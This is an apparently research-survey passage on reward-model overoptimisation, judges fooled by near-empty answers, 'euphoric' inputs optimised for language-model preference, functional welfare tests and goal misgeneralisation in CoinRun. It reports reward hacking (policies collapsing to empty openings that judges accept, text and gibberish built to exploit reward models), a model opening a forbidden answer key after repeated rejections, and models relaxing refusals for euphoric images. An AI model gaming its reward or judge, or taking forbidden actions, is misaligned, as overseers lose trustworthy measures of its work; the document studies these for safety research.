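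The proof uses a policy that gives extremely high-scoring answers slightly more often. Suppose rewards have a heavy tail, with a 1/t³ chance of exceeding t. The policy can raise the average reward by at least 10 by giving answers with rewards above 10,000 one time in a thousand, for a KL divergence of about 0.02. If it uses answers above a million instead, one time in 100,000 is enough, and the divergence drops to 0.0003. With a light tail, such as e^(−t), the same increase requires a divergence of about 10 however large t is, because the probability of extreme answers falls exponentially as their rewards grow. A penalty on KL divergence therefore restrains the policy only when the tail is light.

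The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found light ones, though one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. When they searched directly for high-scoring text, they found that using the best result 1 per cent of the time would have raised average reward by less than 0.03, with a divergence of about 13. Best-of-n may be safer than reinforcement learning because it can only select from answers the starting policy writes. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) bounds how fast the reward from best-of-n can grow with n, which rules out severe catastrophic Goodhart for a broad class of distributions, including some heavy-tailed ones.

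Light-tailed errors do not guarantee good results. Kwa and colleagues proved that true quality keeps improving as the penalty weakens if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. They suspect that independence fails in practice, which would explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality decline even though reward models appear to have light tails. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, a scorer is exactly right about very good and very bad answers but makes large random errors about ordinary ones. Its errors average zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores all go to ordinary answers with large positive errors, so extreme selection for high scores yields answers of average quality.

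*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) works out a similar case for questions with a right answer. Suppose correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out, and both are normally distributed. Best-of-n helps at first and then does harm, because the very highest scores belong to wrong answers. The turning point comes at roughly

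n = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / 2(σ_w − σ_c)²)

where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. If correct answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviations are 1.0 and 1.3, wrong answers catch up at about 260 samples.

Simulations in *Whether or Where?* (2026) agree with the theory about error tails. When the errors were normally distributed and added to true quality, choosing from up to 512 answers never did harm, while the heaviest-tailed errors always produced a downturn. One of the heavy-tailed cases was still improving at 512 answers, although the theory predicts an eventual decline. A developer who sees no harm within the range tested therefore cannot conclude that the errors are harmless.

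### Scoring every one-word answer

The gold-scorer experiments show how much a reward model overrates the answers it scores highest, but not what those answers are like. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is the unit of text a language model works with, often a word or part of one. Models built on Meta's Llama had about 128,000 tokens to score, and those built on Google's Gemma had about 256,000. Because the search covers the whole vocabulary, it is guaranteed to find the highest-scoring single-token answer, whereas a search over images can miss the highest-scoring image.

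The highest- and lowest-scoring tokens, which Christian and colleagues call optimal and pessimal, differed sharply between models. One small Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "love", along with "wonder", "hope" and the obscure coinage "sonder", and its lowest mostly to slurs and words for violence. A Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code.

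Christian and colleagues also asked for the worst thing ever. A model that scored words by how well they answered the question should reverse its ranking, and the models did so to some extent, giving higher scores to negative words. But some tokens, including "sonder" and "depends", scored well on both questions, and many scored badly on both. Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones, even after the researchers allowed for how positive the words were.

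Words for minority groups were among those that reward models scored very low. In a search over short phrases, the word "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring answers to questions about both the greatest thing and the worst thing. A reward model that rated the group itself as bad should have scored the word highly as an answer about the worst thing, so the pattern fits a penalty on mentioning the group at all. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words appear unusually often in the unsafe answers that people rejected, so the models learned to penalise the word instead of the abuse. The penalty could still do harm if a policy learned to avoid mentioning these groups.

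A website where 12,515 volunteers had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts provided an outside standard. The reward models agreed more with one another (average rank correlation 0.55) than with the volunteers (0.29). Volunteers ranked the universe first, while the models placed it about 320th on average. One model ranked "Sports bra" first. The volunteers were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures, so some of the disagreement does not reflect errors in the models. Even so, agreement among reward models is poor evidence that they represent people's preferences accurately.

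Longer answers allow more extreme scores. The Gemma-based model scored "LOVE" at about 4.6 and "LOVE" between pairs of asterisks, which mark bold type, at 9.0. A search over longer answers to a similar question produced a string that ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" and scored 9.7. Christian and colleagues call such strings linguistic "superstimuli". The strings seem to combine something the model scores highly in ordinary text, such as warmth, with formatting quirks that would persuade nobody. Text can also score highly without the warmth. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports meaningless text that leading reward models score above good answers from GPT-5, although these models give random tokens low scores.

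The contrast between "love" and "freedom" was systematic. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the ten models using word lists from psychology and 54 versions of the question. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, and ranked words about relationships lower. When the question asked for the worst thing, the difference reversed, as it should if the models differ in what they treat as good and not just in which words they favour.

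Developers normally build a reward model from an existing language model, and the same difference appeared in the probabilities that the original Llama and Gemma models assigned to these words. Christian and colleagues tested whether human preferences would override it by training new reward models from both, using identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then stabilised. With about 100,000 comparisons it largely closed, but reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from both. A large gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons in an existing pair of reward models, which were trained with a method designed to preserve more of the original language model.

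### Judges that credit empty answers

Some developers use a language model as the judge instead of training a network to output a score. The judge reads a question, a correct reference answer and the policy's answer, then replies yes or no. It can still be fooled, even though it only has to compare two answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how a collapsed training run revealed this weakness. The policy had stopped solving problems and wrote only openings such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", which the judge kept marking as correct.

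They then gave ten near-empty answers, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. On average, Llama 3 70B marked these answers correct 81 per cent of the time, Qwen2.5 72B 67 per cent, GPT-4o 15 per cent, Claude 4 Sonnet 12 per cent and OpenAI's o1 6 per cent. Even the better judges did badly in some cases, with Claude 4 Sonnet accepting a blank space as the answer to 58 per cent of the problems in one mathematics set. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

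More capable judges were not reliably more robust. In the Qwen family, models of 7 and 14 billion parameters accepted fewer empty answers than those of 32 and 72 billion. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five verdicts reduced the largest model's errors but tripled those of the 7-billion model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that stronger reasoning does not necessarily make a judge more robust. Removing the question from the judge's instructions worked much better in mathematics, cutting the largest model's error rate on one set from 88 per cent to zero. This suggests that the judge had not simply been comparing the answer with the reference, though what it was doing instead remains unclear.

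### Telling stable preferences from isolated errors

A very high score may reflect a preference, meaning a consistent tendency in how the scorer judges ordinary answers, or an isolated error that ordinary answers never trigger. Finding the same behaviour in several models does not show which it is, since near-empty answers received high scores from judges built by several companies. Adversarial retraining offers better evidence. Researchers find answers that the scorer overrates, add them to the training data as bad answers, retrain the scorer and see what else changes.

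Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary examples. The resulting judge accepted near-empty answers 0.1 per cent of the time, including kinds that were not in the added data. A judge trained on the ordinary examples alone accepted them 1.1 per cent of the time overall and up to 11.5 per cent in the worst case. Most of the improvement over general-purpose models therefore came from training for the task, and adding the fragments removed most of the remaining errors. Agreement with human graders hardly changed, so the judge's assessment of real answers evidently did not depend on its response to empty ones, as one would expect if the error were isolated.

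Bukharin and colleagues automated the search for overrated answers by training a policy to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored low. The policy succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against three leading reward models. Some of its answers lacked punctuation or had random text in the middle. The researchers then added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each ranking an ordinary answer above an overrated one, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, the same kind of search no longer worked, and policies could train against the reward model for three times as many steps before they began to exploit it.

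This search is a convergence test because it uses disagreement between two scorers as a sign of error. In a simulation with a gold scorer, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 among ordinary answers and −0.70 among those found by the search. The test can miss errors that both scorers share, and two reward models built on Llama would probably share Llama's tendency to favour achievement.

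| Response of the scorer | Changes with the question? | Effect of further training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama- and Gemma-based models favour different values | Yes, it reverses | About 100,000 comparisons largely closed the gap; the gap with Qwen remained |
| Credit for near-empty answers | No, it appears across subjects | Targeted examples almost removed it |
| High scores for text with random insertions | Not tested | The same search failed after two rounds |
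| Low scores for naming minority groups | No, it persists in both directions | Not tested |

The difference in values is the best candidate for a stable preference, and the credit given to empty answers is the clearest isolated error. But the comparison is not quite fair, because Christian and colleagues used general preference data while the other two groups chose examples that targeted the fault. A thousand comparisons chosen to favour relationships over achievement might shift a Llama-based model quickly. Unlike the correction test, retraining can change a system's values as well as its information, so the disappearance of a response does not prove that it was a mistake. It is more informative to check whether the scorer's other judgements stay the same when the response disappears. A failed search also does not show that no overrated answers remain, since a different search might find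 them.

A policy trained against a reward model may not acquire that model's stable preferences. A Gemma-based reward model's ranking of "love" above "freedom" shows how it scores words, but not what a policy trained on it would pursue. Similarly, the policy's collapse in Zhao and colleagues' experiment does not show that it wanted the judge's approval, because reinforcement learning makes any rewarded phrase more likely, whether or not the policy represents the judge.

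Best-of-n leaves the language model and its objectives, if it has any, unchanged across all 60,000 candidates, yet the gold score of the selected answer still rises and then falls as the number of candidates grows. Gao and colleagues found a similar relation between gold and proxy scores under reinforcement learning. The decline alone is therefore no reason to attribute a new objective to the trained policy, and only tests of the policy's own choices could provide such a reason.

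## Inputs optimised to be preferred by language models

In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026), Richard Ren, Kunyang Li and colleagues searched for text and images that a language model would choose over almost anything else. They call these inputs euphorics. The model makes these choices itself, so, unlike a reward model's score, they could be evidence of an objective that the model under study has learned.

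The study's wider subject is functional wellbeing, which is how far an AI system acts as if some experiences benefit it and others harm it (Fortune, 2026). Ren and colleagues leave open whether the models feel anything. The question of objectives does not depend on this, because a system could pursue something without feeling anything when it got it.

### Fitting utilities to choices

*Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) describes how the team measured preferences in 56 models. They put two conversation transcripts into a model's context, formatted as though the model had taken part in both, and asked "Which one of these experiences made you more happy / less sad?" The model had to answer A or B. The conversations ranged from clerical chores and creative work to abuse and jailbreak attempts, in which a user tries to talk the model out of its safety rules.

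The team then gave each experience a utility, a number that is higher the more often the model chooses that experience. They used a Thurstonian model, in which the utility varies from one judgement to the next around an average μ, with standard deviation σ. In its usual form, the chance of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the Center for AI Safety lists an average of 2.30 for positive personal reflection, such as a user sharing good news, and 0.70 for help with code. If both had a standard deviation of 1 (an invented figure), the model would choose the good news 87 per cent of the time.

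The team also estimated a zero point that separates good experiences from bad ones. Jailbreak attempts had the lowest utility on Gemini's list, at −1.63, below conversations with a user in crisis, at −1.34. Safety training may have produced this order by teaching the model to reject jailbreaks. But mass-produced web text written to rank well in search results scored −1.17, about the same as helping with fraud, and developers probably don't train models to refuse the two equally firmly.

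For a second measure, models rated how happy an experience had made them, from 1 to 7. Williams reports that the average correlation between these ratings and the choices was 0.47 across 42 models, so each accounted for about 22 per cent of the variation in the other. The two measures agreed more closely in larger models. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) had also found that stated preferences correlated with behaviour, but only in certain models, and the models' answers were generally inconsistent when the researchers varied the set-up.

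A fitted utility summarises choices without showing what produced them. Williams borrows the philosopher Chandra Sripada's distinction between a value scale that merely reflects preferences and one that generates them. The team found that a linear probe on a model's activations predicted its choices 82.9 per cent of the time, compared with 84.6 per cent for the utilities fitted directly to the choices. But they did not steer the activations along the probe's direction to see whether the choices changed.

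Gilg and colleagues ran such an intervention in a related study, which Williams also discusses. Steering Gemma 3 27B along a preference direction could make it choose a task it would otherwise have turned down. The same method had no effect on a larger Qwen model. Removing the direction from Gemma left its ordinary choices almost unchanged, so the direction is at most one part of how Gemma chooses.

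### Text and images made to be chosen

Ren and colleagues made text euphorics by using reinforcement learning to train a model to write them, with rewards based on the target model's choices. They made image euphorics by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels to make the target model more likely to choose the image. The image method is activation maximisation with the target model's choice as the response, and it has no strong prior to keep the image looking natural.

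The optimised text is easy to read. The example for Qwen 2.5 72B lists pleasant things, including sunlight through leaves, children's laughter, fresh bread, a loved one's hand and a cup of tea. Ren and colleagues report that in contrived settings, models chose such a string over saving a human life. The string may work like the gull's rod, by adding up features that each raise the response a little. This would not require a perceptual error, but the text also mentions soft grass under bare feet, a sensation Qwen has no body to feel.

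The model's preference for this text over a human life also depends on how it interprets the question. A person asked to choose between descriptions of an afternoon and a rescue might compare the two events, or how pleasant the descriptions are to read. If the model compares how pleasant the descriptions are, its choice is no evidence of what it would do if a life were at stake.

The image euphorics look like coloured static to people. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a published walk-through of the study, gives the main results:

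- In a ranking of 644 text descriptions and 30 images, the euphoric images came above 97 to 100 per cent of the texts, including "cancer is cured".
- The average happiness rating rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, although the optimisation had used only forced choices. The tone of the model's open-ended writing also became more positive.
- On the study's index of ordinary interactions, the share that counted as positive rose from 79.3 to 96.3 per cent.
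- An image made for one model had little or no effect on another.

With Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, a version of Qwen that accepts images, the utility of the optimised image rose from about −2 to about 4.5, overtaking the best natural image early in the search. This makes it a superstimulus relative to the natural images tested. Searching in the opposite direction produced images that ranked below 99 per cent of the texts, so the measure did not simply give high scores to anything unusual.

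The meaning of the ranking against text is less clear. Williams states that the study did not test preferences across modalities, though this may refer only to the comparisons of experiences and not to this ranking. Either way, a model that ranks an image above "cancer is cured" may be comparing the experience of seeing a picture with that of reading three words.

### Choosing the same door

A further experiment in *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* tested whether models would seek out the euphoric images. Each model had four unlabelled options, each leading to a different pool of images: euphoric, pleasant natural, unpleasant natural, and optimised to be dispreferred. It had to try each option once and could then choose freely, for 100 rounds in all. Random choice would have led to the euphoric pool 25 per cent of the time. Qwen 2.5 VL 32B chose it 61 per cent of the time, Qwen 3 VL 32B 78 per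 cent and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B 82 per cent.

The models had to find out where each option led, so the result is better evidence than a single rating. A Center for AI Safety newsletter overstates the result by calling it addiction-like behaviour. People with addictions give up other things for the drug, but the models did not have to give up more for one option than for another. All three models also came from one family, and the experiment took place within a single conversation, so it does not show that a model would look for the images if nobody had set up the choice.

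Another experiment came closer to testing what models would actually give up for a euphoric stimulus. The researchers offered euphoric images as a reward while the model was handling unsafe requests, with neutral images as a control. Models complied somewhat more often when offered a euphoric image, but *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports differences between conditions of usually no more than 10 percentage points and mostly below 5. Models would give up a human life for a euphoric text in a hypothetical question, but would seldom relax a refusal for a euphoric image. The stimuli differ, and safety training may outweigh many things a model prefers, but answers to hypothetical questions are still a poor guide to what a model would actually give up.

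### Kittens in the noise

When the team asked models what the euphoric images showed, the models described kittens, baby pandas, smiley faces, a smiling woman holding a laughing baby, and a garden with deer and butterflies. People like these things, and a model trained on human writing would probably rate them highly. The model may therefore have an ordinary preference for kittens and babies and a visual system that wrongly detects them in these images. In terms of the formula r(x) = Σ P(z|x) V(z), the search would have changed P and left V unchanged.

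One such error could produce most of the results. A model that mistakes the picture for a laughing baby will choose it, report being happy, write more cheerfully and return to the door that leads to more such pictures. The measures pass the convergence test, as did those of the imaginary chick that mistook a rod for its parent. Ren and colleagues treat the fact that the measures move together as evidence that they reflect one underlying construct. That may be right, but the construct could be a belief about what is in the picture.

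*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* reports no meaningful drop on tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, and takes this as a sign that the model is not generally confused. This does not count against this account, because a model could mistake one input for something else and still do well on other tasks, just as a person who mistakes a coat on a chair for a cat can still do arithmetic.

Mistaking the noise for kittens would not fully explain why the model preferred it to the best natural image, since the model presumably detects kittens in real photographs of them too. It would have to detect kittens more strongly in the noise than in those photographs, and its preference would have to grow with the strength of the signal. The optimised face image for TRIBE v2 suggests that this is possible, since it produced a higher predicted response in the face area than a photograph of a face did.

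The preference could also cause the descriptions, rather than result from them. The image may act directly on whatever the model uses to evaluate things, and the model may then describe something pleasant because that fits its positive evaluation. When the model is asked what is in a patch of static, it has to give some answer, and "kittens" is a likely one if the rest of the network's activity favours a happy scene.

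A third possibility is the feature reading, on which the model prefers the noise pattern itself. This is less likely given that the images don't transfer between models. We might expect models trained on similar data to share a preference for a pattern in that data, whereas small errors in their visual systems could easily differ. Crawford and colleagues used similar reasoning to separate adversarial bugs from real features, but they compared copies of one network trained on the same images. Separate language models differ in much more than their random starting points, so a failure to transfer between them is weaker evidence of a bug.

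Text euphorics can test this reasoning. Different models interpret "fresh bread" in roughly the same way, so if models have similar preferences but make different visual errors, text euphorics should transfer between them much better than image euphorics do.

### An experiment that could decide

A correction test could separate these explanations. The experimenter would show the model a euphoric image, then give it good evidence that the image contains no kittens, babies or gardens. Because the effect does not transfer between models, a second model could provide this evidence by describing the image as static. The experimenter would then offer the first model the same choices again and check whether its preference for the image fell to the level of ordinary noise while its preference for real photographs of kittens stayed the same.

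If a model chose a noise image less often after being told that it contains no kitten, that alone would not show why it had preferred the image, because language models often defer to what they are told. As a control, the experimenter could give the same correction about a real photograph of kittens, to measure how much a false statement changes the model's choices. The experimenter would also need to check that the model had used the correction, for instance by asking it to pick a picture for a child who wants to see a kitten. If the model stopped picking the noise for the child but still picked it for itself, it would have learned that the image contains no kitten and would still prefer it.

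Another approach is to change what the model has reason to want, like feeding the chick before the test. The experimenter could give the model a task in which pictures of animals and people are useless, without mentioning the noise. A model that mistakes the noise for kittens should then avoid it, while a model that likes the pattern itself has no reason to avoid it.

Researchers could also suppress the activity inside the network that normally signals kittens and babies. The preference should disappear if it depends on seeing them, and survive if the image acts on the evaluation directly. The table gives the result each explanation predicts, assuming the model has understood the correction.

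| Explanation | After a correction | With kitten and baby signals suppressed | Rating of an unrelated essay shown beside the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees kittens that are not there | Falls | Falls | Little change |
| Prefers the pattern itself | Stays high | Stays high | Little change |
| Image acts directly on evaluation | Stays high | Stays high | Rises |

The rise in the index of ordinary interactions weakly supports the last row, because those interactions had nothing to do with kittens. But if the model was rating the image and the interaction together as one experience, imaginary kittens would also have raised the total. Rating the two separately would show which was happening. More than one explanation could be true, since a search that makes an image more likely to be chosen by any available means could use several at once.

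### Edits that people like too

*Visual Persuasion* (2026) instead used edits that keep pictures looking natural to study the choices of vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. It also tested the edited images on people, who were substantially more likely to pick the optimised versions than the originals. The study compared three ways of optimising the images. When people chose directly between the results of these methods, they picked the three at rates of 0.52, 0.51 and 0.48, with no statistically significant differences.

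People and models could be responding to the same visible improvements, so a flaw peculiar to one model's visual system is a less likely explanation here than it is for the static. But restricting the search to natural-looking edits acts as an image prior, so people agree with the models partly because of which images the search could reach.

Agreement between a person and a model also doesn't settle the division between P and V. Suppose a picture of a room for rent is edited to add warmer light. Both may choose the edited picture because they like warm light, or because they infer that the room gets more sun. In the second case, both could be wrong about the room in the same way. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter could give both the room's true hours of sunlight and see whether they still choose the edited picture.

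### Preference, judgement and role-play

Even if a model sees an image correctly, its choice may have several causes. Williams argues that the 2026 experiments do not show functional valence, because the same evidence also fits a preference, a value judgement or role-play. Functional valence means states that play the role that pleasant and unpleasant feelings play in animals, whether or not anyone experiences them.

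Of these alternatives, a preference without valence would count as a learned objective, because the model would still act to bring about what it prefers. A value judgement might not count, because a model can represent a cure for cancer as good without being disposed to do anything about it, just as a person can judge that gold is valuable without trying to get any. In role-play, the model keeps track of what a character would enjoy and answers accordingly.

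The study's question encourages role-play, since asking which experience made a model happier assumes that it can be happy. The text euphoric, with its soft grass and warm tea, may also reflect role-play. Someone imagining a contented person would have good reason to choose those details, and a language model has learned from a great deal of writing by people who do this.

Williams describes a test for a deeper kind of role-play, in which training has taught the model to play one character, the assistant, and all the model's apparent tastes belong to that character. Researchers can steer the model towards other characters, such as a philosopher or an estate agent. If a response that looks like pleasure in abstract debate grows when the model plays the philosopher and shrinks when it plays the estate agent, the response depends on the character. Gilg and colleagues found that their preference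 direction did depend on the character. Some philosophers reply that the character has the mental states. If so, its preferences are real but last only as long as the character does. Such an objective could still guide the model's behaviour for an entire task.

The study's best behavioural evidence came from a tool that let a model end a conversation. Models tended to use it more in conversations with low utility, though this tendency was much stronger in some models than in others. Williams points out that a model could have learned which topics are inappropriate, and could both end a conversation and rate it lower for that reason. Williams also objects that the team did not test a matching action for getting more of a good experience. The four-option experiment partly fills that gap, but Williams discounts it because the options led to images, not to changes in the model's internal states.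 On this view, euphorics are "more like superstimuli" than drugs.

### A less demanding standard

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) defines a model's functional welfare as the behaviours and dispositions that resemble signs of welfare and vary with how well the model represents itself as doing relative to its goals. To apply this definition, researchers need only show that attributing such a state to the model helps to predict what it does, not that a feeling lies behind the behaviour.

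They also answer the objection that developers, who shape both a model and the measures of its welfare, can produce whatever result they like. They accept that training can suppress a single sign, such as sad language, and hold that in such a case there was no useful state to begin with. To distinguish a useful state from a superficial sign, they propose checking whether independent measures move together, whether the state predicts behaviour in settings unlike the one that produced it, and whether training meant to change the state has altered more than the tone of the model's writing.

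Jhaveri and colleagues applied the checks to Gemma 3 27B by repeatedly rejecting its answers. After four rejections of its replies to ordinary requests, another model rated its frustration at 4.58 out of 10, compared with 0.33 in matched conversations without rejection. Other measures also moved towards distress, but self-reports were most negative with a user who kept changing the requirements, while an internal measure of desperation peaked when a user was in crisis. The researchers count this as a partial pass and suspect that a family of related states is involved.

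Such disagreements would also be informative about euphorics. If all the measures depend on one mistaken belief about kittens, an image that raises one measure more should also raise the others more. If different images did best on different measures, that would suggest several causes.

For the second check, the team gave Gemma chances to misbehave after either seven neutral replies or seven rejections. It misbehaved 49 per cent of the time after neutral replies and 65 per cent after rejections, almost entirely because it opened a forbidden answer key more often. The internal measures of frustration and desperation predicted misbehaviour, even though the researchers had fitted them to separate stories that contained none. Each standard deviation increase was associated with about 31 per cent higher odds of misbehaviour. Ratings of how frustrated the model sounded did not predict misbehaviour.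 Steering along the desperation direction did not increase misbehaviour, so the internal state may only be correlated with the cause.

The third check matters because a model's earlier output becomes part of its input, so a model trained to write calmly may behave calmly only because its own calm sentences are in its context. Jhaveri and colleagues therefore gave the original and retrained models identical conversations, written by the original. After the same seven rejections, one model retrained on its own worked solutions, narrated in a neutral tone, misbehaved 16.3 percentage points less than the original. But it also misbehaved less after neutral conversations, so the training had not specifically weakened its reaction to failure.

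Asking each question in a separate copy of the conversation would improve the work on euphorics. If a model first describes an image as adorable kittens and then rates its own happiness, the rating may come from the description. *Desiderata for functional welfare experiments on LLMs* raises the related worry that an intervention could make a model appear happier without changing its underlying state.

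The three checks do not distinguish a preference from an error, and Jhaveri and colleagues did not design them to. A model that wrongly saw kittens in an image would still show convergence, and its error would predict its behaviour in new settings as long as the image was present. Their own experiment avoids this problem because Gemma reads the rejections correctly, so its behaviour after seven of them is a response to something that really happened in the conversation.

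### Models that control their own states

An experimenter could avoid perception by changing the model's internal state directly. Williams proposes a "painkiller test" in which a model can press one of three buttons without being told what they do. One button adds to the direction that supposedly encodes valence, one subtracts from it, and one does nothing. The model then chooses whether to press the same button again. If it seeks the state itself, it should return to the first button, and more strongly when it starts in a negative state, as animals seek painkillers more when they are in greater pain. The model would write nothing between presses, so that it couldn't judge its state by its own cheerful or gloomy text.

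Exploratory experiments, including one with Kimi K2, have given language models tools for steering their own activations. These tools resemble Ring and Orseau's delusion box because they let an agent change its inner state without changing the world. But a tool with a description is a weaker test than an unlabelled button. If the tool is described as producing calm or joy, a model may use it because the character it is playing would want to, or because it assumes the experimenter wants to see what happens.

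Even when the buttons are unlabelled, steering that made a model less inclined to reconsider would also make it press the same button again, whether or not it sought the resulting state. In work with a maze-trained model, Han and colleagues found that steering along a candidate direction changed how confident a model was and how often it abandoned a line of reasoning. The experimenter could remove the steering before each new choice and give the model a record of which button it had pressed. If the model still returned to the first button once the effect had worn off, persistence caused by the steering could not explain the choice.

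## Agents with known training goals, tested in changed conditions

Few people know exactly what a commercial language model's training rewarded, so tests of its preferences start with guesswork. With smaller agents, researchers can choose the reward, train an agent until it earns that reward reliably, and then separate the reward from things that accompanied it during training. The results bear on a dispute about whether a very capable AI would seek out superstimuli of its own.

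### The argument from human tastes

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares argue that building a superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone. *IABIED Book Review* summarises and evaluates their case, part of which rests on human tastes. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the economist Robin Hanson paraphrases this part as the claim that knowing what shaped a mind tells us little about what it will want in other circumstances. Someone who knew only how we evolved could not easily have predicted that we would like ice cream, sex with contraception, or sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener.

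The argument has two premises. The first is that many different wants would have produced the same behaviour in the original environment, so training could not select among them. The second is that a more capable mind can create options that its training never included, and will choose those that best satisfy whatever it happens to want. For example, ancestral humans who liked sweetness ate fruit because nobody could yet make ice cream.

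Sucralose is the most useful example because people still enjoy it when they know what it is, as the feature reading predicts. But many choose it to avoid sugar, so it also shows one goal limiting how another is satisfied.

A good answer to the argument is that human tastes were broadly predictable. Sugar, fat and salt were scarce and useful to early humans, so an observer could have guessed that their descendants would like food with more of all three, though not that they would eat it frozen. The examples are also selective, since they leave out the many tastes that have changed little, such as thirst for water. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that a broad prediction is not enough. If training left an AI with a liking for signs of human approval, we might correctly predict that it would seek stronger signs and still not know whether it would need any people to produce them.

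### Turner's replies

Alexander Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, from 2022, opposes a different prediction, that an AI trained by reinforcement learning will pursue reward itself. Turner's premise concerns what reward does during training. In the simplest policy-gradient method, called REINFORCE, each step changes the network's weights θ by

Δθ = α R ∇log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and ∇log π(a|s) is the change in the weights that would raise this probability fastest. R is the reward that followed, and α is a small constant. Reward sets the size of the change, but the network need not perceive or represent it. If an agent runs right and touches a coin, the update makes running right more likely in similar situations, whether the network was responding to the coin, the wall behind it or neither.

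The essay defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. For example, it would choose to get the reward for eating pizza without eating any. An agent can earn high reward throughout training and still not meet this definition.

Turner added a note in 2023 limiting the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, in which the agent learns how to act without learning to predict the consequences. The argument doesn't cover an agent that plans by predicting the reward for each action and choosing the highest, since that agent optimises predicted reward by design. Language models are also trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. If a model sometimes reasons about what would score well, and this reasoning leads to high reward, training can strengthen it. Turner's argument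 shows that reinforcement learning doesn't produce reward-seeking by definition, but it doesn't rule out that it sometimes will.

Turner also doubts that training would produce an agent that searches for whatever input its own evaluations would score highest. A shopper who wants ripe tomatoes may judge them by their redness, but she won't look for redder lamps if she knows that red light makes tomatoes look riper. Hibbard's agent declined the delusion box for much the same reason.

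However, an agent can end up with such inputs without looking for them. If the shopper does not know about the lamps, visits a thousand stalls and buys the reddest tomato she sees, she will probably buy one from under a red lamp. An agent that considers very many plans and picks the one it rates highest has the same problem as best-of-n sampling, which favours answers that the reward model overrates. Whether the agent goes wrong depends on how well it knows the faults in its own evaluations and how widely it searches.

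Both sides agree that a learned objective can differ from the reward that produced it, and researchers can test this directly in small agents.

### Agents that ran past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level as competently as before.

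This is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent kept its skills in the new levels but used them to reach the wrong place. Falling into every pit would have shown a loss of skill instead.

An agent that ignores the coin may still touch it by accident, so the raw success rate can overstate its interest in coins. In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with a baseline of 55.50 per cent. Skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly explain the small difference.

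These researchers have an advantage over anyone studying gulls because they know what the reward was. Biologists still disagree about what selection favoured in gull chicks' response to stripes. In CoinRun, only the coin brought a reward, so an agent that runs past it is not pursuing what its training rewarded.

The agent might still have the coin as its goal but fail to recognise it away from the wall. Langosco and colleagues found some evidence against this. Their training method produces an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, whose estimates of future reward are used to train the actor. They compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

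In the next test, the agent could pass through the end wall. The critic gave its highest estimates when the agent was just in front of the wall, so an agent pursuing what the critic rated highly should have stopped there or come back. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right. The critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right, although both were trained on the same coin rewards.

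A search for the image that the critic rates highest would probably produce something like an end wall, and anyone who took that image for the agent's goal would be wrong about what the agent does. The result also supports Turner, since the policy does not seek the inputs that its own critic rates highest. But the actor never uses the critic while playing, so the result may not apply to an agent that uses its evaluations to plan.

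### A goal or a habit

Moving right could be an objective or just a habit. Langosco and colleagues propose a way to measure the difference, using work by Laurent Orseau and others that compares two explanations of an agent's path τ. The first assumes that the agent was pursuing some goal R:

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ|R) η(R)

Here η(R) is the probability given to each goal before seeing the path, and p(τ|R) is the probability that an agent with that goal would take that path. The probability p_dev(τ) is calculated in the same way, but for fixed rules of behaviour that pursue no goal. If the path is more probable under the goals than under the fixed rules, it looks goal-directed.

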